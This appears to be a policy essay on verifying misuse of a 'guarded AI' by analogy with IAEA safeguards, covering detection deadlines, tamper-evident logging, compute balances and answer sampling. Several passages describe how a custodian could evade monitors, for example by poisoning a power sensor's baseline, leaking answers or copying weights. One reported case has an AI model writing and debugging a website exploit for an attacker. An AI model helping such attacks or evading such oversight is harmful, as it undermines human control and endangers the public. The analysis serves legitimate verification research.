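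Anthropic had already concluded in June that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A custodian is well resourced and may be able to switch the safeguards off. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that expert uplift matters more than novice uplift for the gravest risks and will come first. That seems right for a custodian, though the benefit may be hard to see in success rates, because a competent weapons team might have succeeded anyway and the AI would then mainly save it time.

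Uplift also varies with the task. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions before the laboratory trial began. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that could be solved entirely at a computer. Novices given AI models from the same period as the laboratory trial were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The same generation of AI therefore gave an uplift of about four on computer tasks and perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory.

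Danger also does not rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

The main obstacle for inspectors is that they can't make a custodian run a real weapons programme again without the AI to see how much difference it made. Trials could help them decide in advance which kinds of answers deserve attention, as estimates of how much material a bomb needs helped the IAEA set its significant quantity (SQ). But trials can't show how much help a particular custodian has already received.

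### What the developers' thresholds rate

AI companies already have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic uses two. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

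As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, but it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. In November, it came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

Both thresholds rate what a model could do for someone. They are like an estimate of how much plutonium a reactor could make in a year, which helps inspectors decide how closely to watch the reactor but doesn't show how much plutonium has left the building. A model above CB-1 that has only answered questions about wheat has not helped anyone make a weapon, and its rating would stay the same if its custodian then asked it ten thousand questions about toxins.

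The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The IAEA uses similar reasoning when it sets the SQ at the amount of nuclear material for which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. But the companies apply the test to a whole model, so there is no amount of use below which they can stop worrying.

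Anthropic's experts also score uplift directly, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches, and 4 means insights that few experts could provide. An inspectorate could try scoring each exchange in a custodian's log on this scale.

But experts disagree on the scores. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which is about a 3, and a third gave it 0. Two weighings of the same can of plutonium would not differ by that much. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on human-run evaluations like these. They are slow and expensive even for one model, and a busy laboratory might produce thousands of exchanges a week.

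### Counting the missing steps

An inspectorate could instead count the steps towards a weapon that the custodian has newly become able to carry out. Specialists would draw up a confidential list of the steps for each known type of weapon, much as IAEA planners map the paths by which a country could obtain bomb material. They would estimate which steps the custodian had already mastered, then search the log for answers that supplied any of the others.

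This unit deals with several of the earlier problems. A repeated answer counts only once, and an answer the custodian already knew doesn't count. The unit also has a natural end point, because once no steps are missing, nobody can exclude the possibility of a weapon. It also covers cases where the AI does the work instead of explaining it. RAND, a US research organisation, notes that biological design software generally needs specialist users, and that AI agents may remove this barrier. If an AI runs the software for a team, the team has gained a step even if it has learned nothing.

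Suppose a weapon takes twelve steps, and one government lacks five of them while another lacks only one. If an AI's answer supplies a step that both lack, the first government is still four steps short, but the second has everything it needs. The significant quantity would be five steps for the first country and one for the second, whereas the IAEA uses the same 8 kilograms of plutonium for every country. Governments that complain of favouritism when the agency plans inspections country by country would complain much more about a significant quantity that varied by country.

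The IAEA assumes that every government is fully prepared except for what it diverts. If an AI inspectorate assumed the same, it would treat every custodian as one step short, and any answer that supplied a step on the list would be a significant quantity. That rule is simple, but it gives up the main advantage of a significant quantity, which is that inspectors can let small discrepancies pass.

Specialists could also disagree about the steps, since one might count as a single step what another counts as three. A person who has an answer may also be unable to carry it out. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with AI got further at almost every step but did not finish the core tasks more often. The trial does show that researchers can define steps in advance and check whether people have completed them, at least when they can watch the laboratory as well as the log.

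### Metering computing time

Computing time spent on restricted questions, measured in processor-hours, is the most physical of the five units. Unlike an answer, which a custodian can copy, a processor-hour can be used only once. Inspectors could add up processor-hours as they do kilograms and compare the total with the custodian's electricity use and invoices.

A spending limit suits discoveries that take a long search. A limit well below the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on HAWK would have flagged the project before it finished. But the attack on the weakened version of AES cost about the same and has no practical use against the full cipher. A failed search can also cost as much as a successful one, so many alarms would come from honest scientists who were stuck.

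Computing time works worst as a unit for dangerous knowledge that already exists. An AI can explain a known method in seconds, and the custodian can copy the explanation without using the AI again. Inspectors would also have to keep revising the limit. Anthropic says that a year before it published the HAWK attack, language models couldn't break the most basic ciphers, so a limit based on their performance at that time would have been useless by July 2026. Unless inspectors count all computing time, they also still have to decide which questions are restricted.

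### Which unit fits which weapon

A new unit is least necessary for nuclear weapons. Advice can't replace the plutonium a government needs to build one, so the IAEA's kilograms remain the better measure even if an AI makes the rest of the work easier.

For attacks on cryptography, no amount is small enough to ignore, so an inspectorate would do better to list the systems that matter and treat any new attack on one of them as significant. The IAEA similarly aims to notice a single missing fuel assembly at a research reactor. Computing time could help inspectors decide which projects to look at first.

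New kinds of chemical or biological weapon are the hardest case, because nobody can list the steps or write down the correct answers in advance. Computing time is the only one of the five units that inspectors can use without recognising the weapon, provided they meter all of it. Even then, it doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are, only how much effort went into them.

Missing steps are the closest measure to a true significant quantity, and they work best for known chemical and biological weapons. The materials for these weapons are often easier to get than plutonium, so knowledge and skill are a larger part of the barrier. Specialists can list the steps, and uplift trials on harmless substitutes can show which ones an AI helps people complete. The inspectorate could then set the limit one step short of a complete path. It would have to keep both the list and each custodian's starting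 point secret, so outsiders could not check the limit as they can check the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium.

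## How quickly would misuse of answers have to be detected?

An inspectorate that had settled which answers mattered would still need a deadline for detecting their misuse. The IAEA derives its deadlines from conversion time. For a guarded AI, the equivalent would be the time between receiving an answer and having a usable weapon. No published table lists these times. The evidence covers only parts of the interval, which varies enormously with the kind of weapon.

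### From an answer to a weapon

Software attacks leave an attacker the least to do after the AI answers, because a working program can be almost the whole weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used the company's Claude models against European political parties and media in spring 2026. In a single session, Claude helped the hacktivist write and debug an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The attack then worked on at least four real sites.

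A criminal group described in the same report went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. These attackers used AI throughout, so the times don't isolate the effect of any one answer. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but that comparison is more about the number of people needed than about time. Similarly, anyone who had the HAWK attack could try it immediately on a computer.

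With biological weapons, far more work remains after the AI has answered. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans in about an hour, but that would not have made the experiments themselves any faster.

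The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) notes that biological designs produced by AI often fail, so scientists have to test them, but that testing them is still much faster than producing designs by hand, and AI agents can automate part of the cycle. In one small measured example of time saved, the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI saved novices six days in growing cells. There is no published estimate of how long it takes to get from an answer to a biological weapon, or of how much AI shortens that time. Studies of real weapons development are rare because they are expensive and raise legal and ethical problems. Chemical weapons have received even less attention.

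A government that got an answer about nuclear weapon design would still have to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Iraq spent most of a decade trying to do.

| Weapon | Main work left after the answer | Evidence on how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Software attack | Testing the program and reaching the target | Hours in some of Anthropic's cases |
| Biological weapon | Laboratory work, production and testing | No published estimate of the whole interval |
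| Nuclear weapon | Obtaining the material and making the components | IAEA estimates of 7 days to 12 months, but only once the government has the material |

### If everything else is ready

If an AI inspectorate copied the IAEA's assumption of a fully prepared government, it would assume that a misuser lacked only the AI's answer, and every detection interval would be shorter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government needs six months to equip a laboratory and train its staff, then the answer to a hard design problem and four months of experiments to make the answer work. If the AI supplies the answer on the first day, the weapon is ten months away. If the laboratory is already equipped and staffed, the weapon is four months away. If further answers from the AI also halve the time for experiments, it is two months away. Of the eight months' difference between the first case and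 the last, six come from the assumption about the laboratory and only two from the AI.

Conversion time therefore covers only the work that cannot begin until the answer arrives. Nuclear engineers can rehearse before they have any plutonium, so they have very little left to do once they get it. Biologists should have more left to do, because they can't test a design they haven't seen. Even under the worst-case assumption, that laboratory work should take some weeks or months, though nobody can say how many for a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

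For nuclear weapons, the assumption would require the AI inspectorate to suppose that the custodian's government already had a secret stock of plutonium, and that an answer about weapon design could lead to a bomb within weeks. This is odd because IAEA inspectors are already watching for such a stock. Where they have found nothing suspicious, the AI inspectorate could reasonably allow more time for detection, much as the IAEA does for spent fuel in countries with the broader conclusion. It could not do this in the five nuclear-weapon states, which already have the material.

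There is less to rely on in biology, where the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which may stop a buyer who has the knowledge but not the material. This screening doesn't cover a government that makes its own DNA.

### Knowledge cannot be returned

A custodian could return diverted plutonium but not a diverted answer, because the people who read the answer would still know what it said after the custodian deleted the file.

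One of Anthropic's cases shows how little a developer can undo after detecting misuse. In May 2026 its biology classifier blocked a grant application for work intended to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. It banned the accounts and helped take down the relay network, but the platform's operator regained access within days. The chikungunya research continued to advance, and Anthropic had no way to take back what the researchers already knew.

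Routine inspection is also weaker because answers are permanent. If inspectors count a store of plutonium on 1 June and find none missing, any diversion from it must happen after that date, so the period for detecting it starts again. But a research team found on 1 June not to have misused an answer still has the answer and could misuse it the next day. A custodian could obtain it honestly for a vaccine project and pass it to a weapons laboratory five years later without adding anything to the AI's log.

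The inspectorate may never see the moment of diversion, so it would have to start counting the conversion time when the AI releases the answer. Within that time, it could judge whether the custodian had a good reason to ask. People who monitor laboratories and purchases would have to watch for later misuse, because the inspectorate could not guarantee that the answer would stay in peaceful use.

Detection can still help if somebody can make the knowledge less useful. A software company can fix the flaw that an attack exploits, and governments can prepare vaccines or block the sale of equipment. These responses take time, so the deadline for detection has to be earlier by that amount.

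### Deriving two goals

If C is the conversion time and R is the time others need to respond, the latest detection that still gives timely warning comes

C − R

after the release of the answer. Suppose a biological weapon would take 120 days and a useful response 45. Inspectors would have 75 days. Now suppose an attack program is ready in one day and the owners of the vulnerable systems need 30 days to repair them. The result is −29 days, so inspectors would have to detect the misuse four weeks before it happened.

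A negative result means no inspection schedule can be fast enough, so somebody has to examine the answer before the custodian receives it. Daley makes a related point about agreements to limit the training of powerful AI models. If inspectors detect a forbidden model only after its makers have trained and copied it, he writes, the system "provides information, not a warning".

The inspectorate would therefore require review before release for answers that others could not counter in time. For the rest, it would aim to detect misuse within the conversion time. Subtracting R from the conversion time would set a stricter goal, but R depends on how fast governments act, and the IAEA's experience suggests that they may need years. Like the nuclear goals, a goal equal to the conversion time would not guarantee timely warning.

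Scientist AI's guardrail already holds back each answer before release while the predictor estimates the harm the answer could do. The inspectorate could make its own approval a further condition of release, provided that the custodian could not switch that condition off.

If reviewers held back only the alarming answers, the custodian would learn from the delay that the AI had found something, which can be a good reason to keep looking. Reviewers would do better to hold every answer to a listed question for the same length of time, including answers that contain nothing useful. The delay would then not reveal whether the AI had found something, but a larger number of honest scientists would have to wait.

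### What the waiting would cost

Suppose a scientist using a guarded AI sends 23 prompts a day, as the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial did, and that 2% of the questions are on the inspectorate's list. Over 100 working days, reviewers would hold 46 answers. If they held each one for a working day and the scientist could do nothing useful in the meantime, the project would take 146 working days instead of 100. If 10% of the questions were on the list, it would take 330 working days.

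Those are upper limits, because scientists usually have other work and can submit several questions together. The reviewers' workload is harder to reduce. With 500 scientists and a 2% list, the reviewers would receive 230 answers a day. At half an hour each, reading them would take 115 hours, which is full-time work for about 15 people with rare expertise.

The inspectorate could instead approve whole projects in advance, so that a team waits two weeks once and then works freely. Anthropic favours something similar for its own customers. In two of its cases, the classifier did little to impede researchers redesigning toxins and venoms, because the same work could lead to painkillers or poisons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes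 for trusted users. This makes sense when the developer is judging outsiders, but a custodian that wants a weapon would grant its own weapons team trusted status, so the approval would have to come from the inspectorate.

If misuse is detected only after answers are given, scientists get their answers immediately, though some have to explain a question later. If the goal were to detect misuse within 30 days and inspectors needed 10 days to investigate anything suspicious, they would have to examine the records at least every 20 days. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Spending two hours with each team would take 70 hours a month, which is manageable. However, any dangerous answer the inspectors find will already have been given to the user.

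Review before release should therefore cover as few answers as possible. Reviewing answers that people can get elsewhere is also pointless. In the chikungunya case, the platform came to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. If a guarded AI made scientists wait a day for an answer that another model could provide in seconds, it would delay honest custodians by a day without hindering dishonest ones.

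### The deadlines already in law

Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for AI companies, though for a stage other than detection. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California enacted its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. In the European Union, companies can follow a code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models or meet their legal duties in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

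| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

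The New York triggers come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the California triggers from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the European triggers from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California also requires a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate (2026) bill introduced in January has the same rule.

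All these deadlines start once the developer knows something, so a developer that never looked might never have to report. They limit the time from discovery to report, whereas the IAEA's goals limit the time from diversion to discovery. Suppose somebody misuses a model on 1 March, causing harm that the law covers, and the developer finds out on 1 June. A report would be due by 4 June in New York and by 16 June in California, which is 95 or 107 days after the misuse. New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but it shortens the total delay by only about a tenth.

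New York's wording makes evidence harder to ignore, because the clock starts when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if it avoids drawing the conclusion. Under the EU code, which goes further, developers should search for signs of trouble in police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers. These sources are useful for learning about harm that is already public but are unlikely to reveal a secret weapons project.

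The definition of an incident causes a bigger delay. Under California's law and the New York bill, misuse of a model to help create a weapon becomes a reportable incident only when harm results. The harm must come from a catastrophic risk, which both define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A custodian could spend two years developing a pathogen with an AI's help and store it in a freezer without triggering either reporting deadline. The EU code recognises near misses, but developers include them as background to a report on a serious incident and can omit them from the first report.

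Both texts also exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and the New York bill applies only to nongovernmental developers. These rules would largely not cover a government that held a guarded AI, although nuclear safeguards were designed to check that kind of custodian.

One requirement comes closer to routine inspection because it applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Every three months, or on another schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But the developer writes the assessment and doesn't have to list the questions its staff asked.

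Relying on developers makes some sense, since they see the evidence first. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. But a duty to report quickly depends on the company reporting honestly, so it is not much use when the company itself is misusing the model.

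### How long misuse has lasted in practice

Developers could show which detection goals are realistic by publishing the time from first misuse to detection. Anthropic's case studies of operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 come closest to this. They give the length of some operations, but not a standard measure of how long detection took.

The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so its traffic looked like that of legitimate customers. Criminals used another stolen key for about three weeks. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, although the classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models. These periods equal the detection time only if detection ended the misuse.

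Detecting misuse within three or four weeks would be soon enough for a weapon that still needed three months of laboratory work, but far too slow for a software attack. Three weeks is about 170 times as long as the three hours in which criminals took over that company's cloud systems.

The published cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because they include only the misuse that Anthropic found. If a developer caught five operations after three weeks each and missed five others, its published average would be three weeks. The cases also all involve outsiders, whom the company was trying to catch. Nobody has published a detection time for misuse by a custodian.

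The EU code already asks developers to report when each serious incident began and ended. If they also reported when they first noticed it, regulators could calculate a detection time for every reported case. These reports would leave out misuse that nobody noticed, so an inspectorate could also plant harmless imitations of misuse among the custodian's questions and record how long its own staff took to find them and how many they missed.

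## How could an inspectorate see what the custodian asks?

An inspectorate can detect misuse of a guarded AI only if it can find out what the custodian asks. The IAEA has spent decades developing ways to check a government's own account of its nuclear material. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools and judged how hard each would be to introduce.

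Krawec gave a high rating to a public database of news, company announcements, leaks and research papers about AI, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use to follow each country. Independent researchers could build the AI database without permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies got a medium rating because they already publish some information about their models. A compulsory inventory of each data centre's hardware got a low rating because no international body has the power to demand it.

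These ratings are almost the reverse of what an inspectorate needs. A database of public information might reveal a new data centre, but not what somebody typed into a model running there. Krawec also looked for counterparts in model development and computing hardware, not in the use of a finished model, where four other nuclear tools have closer counterparts.

| Nuclear tool | Counterpart for a guarded AI | Readiness |
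|---|---|---|
| Records the operator cannot take back | A tamper-evident log of every question and answer | Parts exist, the whole system is a proposal |
| Material balance | Computing time used, compared with answers recorded | One sensor tested on one chip, the balance is a proposal |
| Seals, cameras and inspectors on site | The same, in a data centre | Usable now, if the custodian agrees |
| Search for secret plants | Search for undeclared copies of the model | Satellite images and intelligence exist, reliable tracking of chips is a proposal |

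### Shavit's 232 inspectors

The first close analogue of the IAEA's goals concerned training AI models. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could detect whether anyone had trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. Under the proposal, software built into each AI chip would save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's training records.

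Shavit set values for three of the four quantities used in the nuclear system. The amount that matters is a training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Inspectors should have a 90% chance of detecting such a run within 30 days of its end, anywhere among 10 million chips worldwide.

If each chip is three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, about 105 chips could finish the run in a year. A chip picked at random has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them and holding a usable fingerprint. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumed one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021.

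The formula has no term for false alarms. The number of checks rises steeply as the forbidden training run gets smaller. With H100 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3's in 2020 would take 2.4 million checks a year. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, so the inspectorate would have to keep growing to enforce the same rule.

Later studies moved away from relying on the chips' own reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that the security features in current chips probably have flaws a government could exploit, and that fixing them might mean replacing millions of chips. They considered it more promising to use separate devices that record the chips' network traffic or power use. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that nobody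 could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

These studies also cover the use of finished models, though mostly on a large scale. Baker and colleagues deal with thousands of chips running for months, and they concede that a powerful model might be dangerous in smaller-scale use. Shavit's calculation doesn't apply to use. A custodian that trained its model openly and legally would pass all 232,000 checks, whatever it then asked the model.

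### A log the custodian can't rewrite

A custodian could hand over its own log, but inspectors would not know whether it had deleted or altered anything. Part of this problem can be solved with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from data. Changing one letter of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. If the custodian gives inspectors the hash of each record when the record is made, it can keep the text secret, and inspectors will still catch it if it rewrites the record later.

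This resembles the "mailbox" declarations that some nuclear operators send the IAEA, except that inspectors can't read the contents until they ask. Inspectors also need to know that the log is complete, because a custodian could leave a question out before calculating any hashes.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passed through. The hashes would go to the inspectors along an optical fibre. A simple glass splitter would send an identical copy of the signal to the custodian, so the custodian could confirm that only hashes were leaving. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the custodian to produce the matching data. If the custodian couldn't, it would fail the inspection.

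Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. Much of the technology is already in use elsewhere. Stock exchanges, for example, copy and time-stamp their network traffic for auditors.

The inspectors would also need to know that the recorded answer came from the declared model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditing method in which the provider publishes a hash of its model in advance and keeps a record of the calculations behind each answer, at about 1 kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word). Auditors choose answers at random, and the provider must prove that the declared model produced them. The method protects customers from a provider that secretly uses a different model. When the customer is the custodian's own weapons team, it has no reason to ask for an audit, so the inspectorate would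 have to receive the records and choose the answers itself.

Checks of this kind would be especially useful for Scientist AI, because its guardrail is ordinary software outside the predictor. If the custodian had to register the guardrail's settings along with the model, inspectors could rerun a recorded question under those settings. If the log contained a probability where the registered guardrail returned "noprediction", inspectors would know that somebody had changed or bypassed the guardrail, without having to decide what the question was for.

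A harder problem is that answers are small enough to smuggle past the recorder. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers ways to do this, such as radio signals or power-line fluctuations, and thinks it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits per second than to stop them entirely. That is a sensible target for a system meant to catch hidden training or large-scale use. But a 500-word answer is only about 24,000 bits as plain text, so a leak of 1,000 bits per second would carry it out in 24 seconds. Someone inside the building could also read the answer on an unrecorded screen.

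### Balancing computing time

If a custodian keeps a question out of the log, the chips still have to do the work of answering it. Inspectors could therefore draw up a balance much like the one for plutonium:

computing time unaccounted for = time the chips spent working − time the recorded answers required.

Suppose 1,000 chips run for 30 days, providing 720,000 chip-hours, and inspectors can close the balance with a standard deviation of 1%, or 7,200 chip-hours. The IAEA expects the same percentage of reprocessing plants. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest gap inspectors could detect with 95% probability would be 3.29 standard deviations, or about 23,700 chip-hours. If one chip takes one minute to produce an answer, a custodian could hide about 1.4 million answers in that gap.

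The balance would be more useful for detecting long searches. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the $100,000 spent on the HAWK attack would buy about 33,000 chip-hours, enough to stand out. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that small deployments could go undetected within the margins of error of sensors that measure power use.

The best experimental evidence so far comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detection program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or doing its declared work of answering prompts. It then had to detect when somebody was secretly training a model in between, without having been given any examples of training.

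It caught all 188 hidden episodes, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds, with a typical delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

Kimpson also showed how a custodian could defeat the sensor. Inspectors have to record the declared work first, and the custodian controls the chip while they do. In one test, slipping 18 five-second stretches of training into the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold was enough to stop the sensor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The sensor also raised no alarm during honest work, so nothing seemed wrong.

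Even a perfect version of this sensor would help only a little in detecting misuse. It can distinguish training a model from answering a question, but not a forbidden question from a permitted one, because answering either draws current in the same way.

### Guards, seals and people who talk

An inspectorate could begin with the least sophisticated tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, while the vast majority of other methods needed years of research.

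On-site inspectors would mainly protect the recorder. They could check that no cable bypassed it, that nobody installed an unrecorded terminal, and that visitors did not leave with storage drives. Seals would help them notice if anyone had opened a cabinet. Cankaya doesn't expect seals alone to be enough against a government, because a capable adversary may have ways around them that inspectors don't know about. He would add continuous guarding and send randomly chosen components away for examination.

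An inspectorate could also learn from people who work for the custodian. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews among the six approaches they examine, and consider them the most ready to use because they need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 people who had contributed to its GPT-4 model, and any project that size is hard to keep secret. But asking a finished model for help with a weapon might take only a few carefully chosen people, so Baker and colleagues doubt that interviews and whistleblowers would be reliable for detecting small-scale use.

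### A second copy in another building

All these tools monitor a building the custodian has declared. The custodian might also run a copy of the model at an undeclared site, as Iraq did when it enriched uranium. Outsiders could look for Iraq's construction work, but a custodian that already has a trained model only needs to copy the file. Shavit warned that people could copy a finished model without being detected and run it on consumer hardware.

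Stopping a copy of the model from leaving is more promising than finding it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside one closely monitored data centre. The model's size helps the inspectors, because a larger file takes longer to leak. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits, so the leak that could transmit an answer in 24 seconds would need about 250 years to transmit the model.

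That protection does little if the custodian copied the model before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors would have to be present from training onward, or accept the custodian's word that no earlier copy existed. The IAEA faces a similar problem when it begins work in a country that already has nuclear material, but it can at least compare the declared stock with what the country's reactors should have produced. Inspectors could not check for copies of a model this way, because a model carries no record of how many times someone has copied it.

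The inspectorate could also look for the hardware a hidden copy would run on. Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from manufacture to destruction, with random checks that they are still where their owners say. Existing chips would be hard to trace, and small quantities might be exempt. Satellite images, purchase records and national intelligence agencies could all help find large hidden data centres. The less hardware a copy needs, the more the inspectorate would have to rely on intelligence, which other governments might be unwilling to share or unable to prove.

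### Reading a million answers

Now suppose the log is complete and the inspectors may read any of it. The custodian's scientists have received one million answers in a year, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one diverted answer. Assume for now that the inspectors recognise every diverted answer they read.

The IAEA's rule for sampling drums of plutonium also works here. With N = 1,000,000 and β = 0.1, inspectors must read about 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/d)) answers, where d is the number of answers diverted. The last column of the table assumes half an hour per answer and a working year of 1,800 hours.

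| Diverted answers | Answers to read | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 | 250 |
| 20 | 108,700 | 30 |
| 200 | 11,450 | 3 |

Finding a single diverted answer from one custodian would therefore take more staff than Shavit's plan for watching every AI chip in the world. The sample is manageable only if misuse involves hundreds of answers, so the choice of significant quantity largely determines how much work inspection takes. A store with 100 drums of plutonium is much easier to inspect, because a government would have to empty four drums, or 4% of the store, to get one significant quantity. Twenty answers in a million are only 0.002%, a share 2,000 times smaller.

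Proposals for checking AI use can look more reassuring because they express misuse as a percentage rather than a count. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of revealing false records if 0.1% of the records were false. In a log of one million answers, that would be 1,000 false records. The same paper considers a company that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 11,000 random checks found nothing wrong, auditors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly 4.8 million requests.

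Inspectors can read less by sorting the log first. If a classifier flagged the 2% of answers on sensitive subjects, or 20,000 answers, and these included all 20 diverted answers, inspectors would need to read only about 2,200 of the flagged answers, a little more than half a year's work for one person. But this assumes that the classifier misses none of the diverted answers, which are the ones a custodian would try hardest to make look harmless.

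Cankaya points out that keeping records would also let inspectors screen old logs again with better software. A custodian would therefore have to anticipate what future software might detect. The prospect of discovery years later could deter some misuse, although the discovery itself would usually come too late to stop the weapon.

### Missed answers and false alarms

Real inspectors will not recognise every diverted answer. If they recognise a fraction r of those they read, the chance of finding at least one of d diverted answers in a sample of n becomes

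1 − (1 − r × n/N)^d.

If 20 of one million answers are diverted, inspectors who recognise every diverted answer they read must read about 108,700 answers for a 90% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half, they must read about 217,500. If they recognise only 10%, reading all one million gives them an 88% chance, so no sample is large enough. If there is only one diverted answer to find, their chance of finding it can't be higher than their chance of recognising it when they read it.

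These figures probably overstate the chance of detection. The formula treats each diverted answer as an independent chance to detect misuse, but a custodian is likely to disguise them all in the same way, so an inspector who is fooled by the first may also be fooled by the other nineteen.

An AI program could read the whole log, so the inspectorate wouldn't have to rely on a sample, but false alarms would matter more. If the program wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a million harmless answers will produce 1,000 false alarms. If there are also 20 diverted answers and the program flags half of them, about 1% of its alarms will be genuine.

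The IAEA traditionally allowed at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for each material balance. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole log to 5%, the program could make only about one error in 20 million harmless answers. To be 95% confident that it was that accurate, testers would have to run it on almost 60 million answers they knew to be harmless and find no errors.

That standard is much stricter than an inspectorate needs if an alarm only prompts a closer look. Staff could read 1,000 flagged answers in 500 hours, at half an hour each. They could also treat the total number of alarms as the IAEA treats material unaccounted for. If the errors were independent and their true rate was known, honest use would produce about 1,000 alarms with a standard deviation of about 32. An excess of 3.29 standard deviations, or about 104 alarms, would then be detectable with roughly 95% probability.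 But the error rate would shift whenever honest scientists took up a new subject, so a laboratory that started work on toxins could look like a weapons programme within a month.

### Why a flagged answer proves so little

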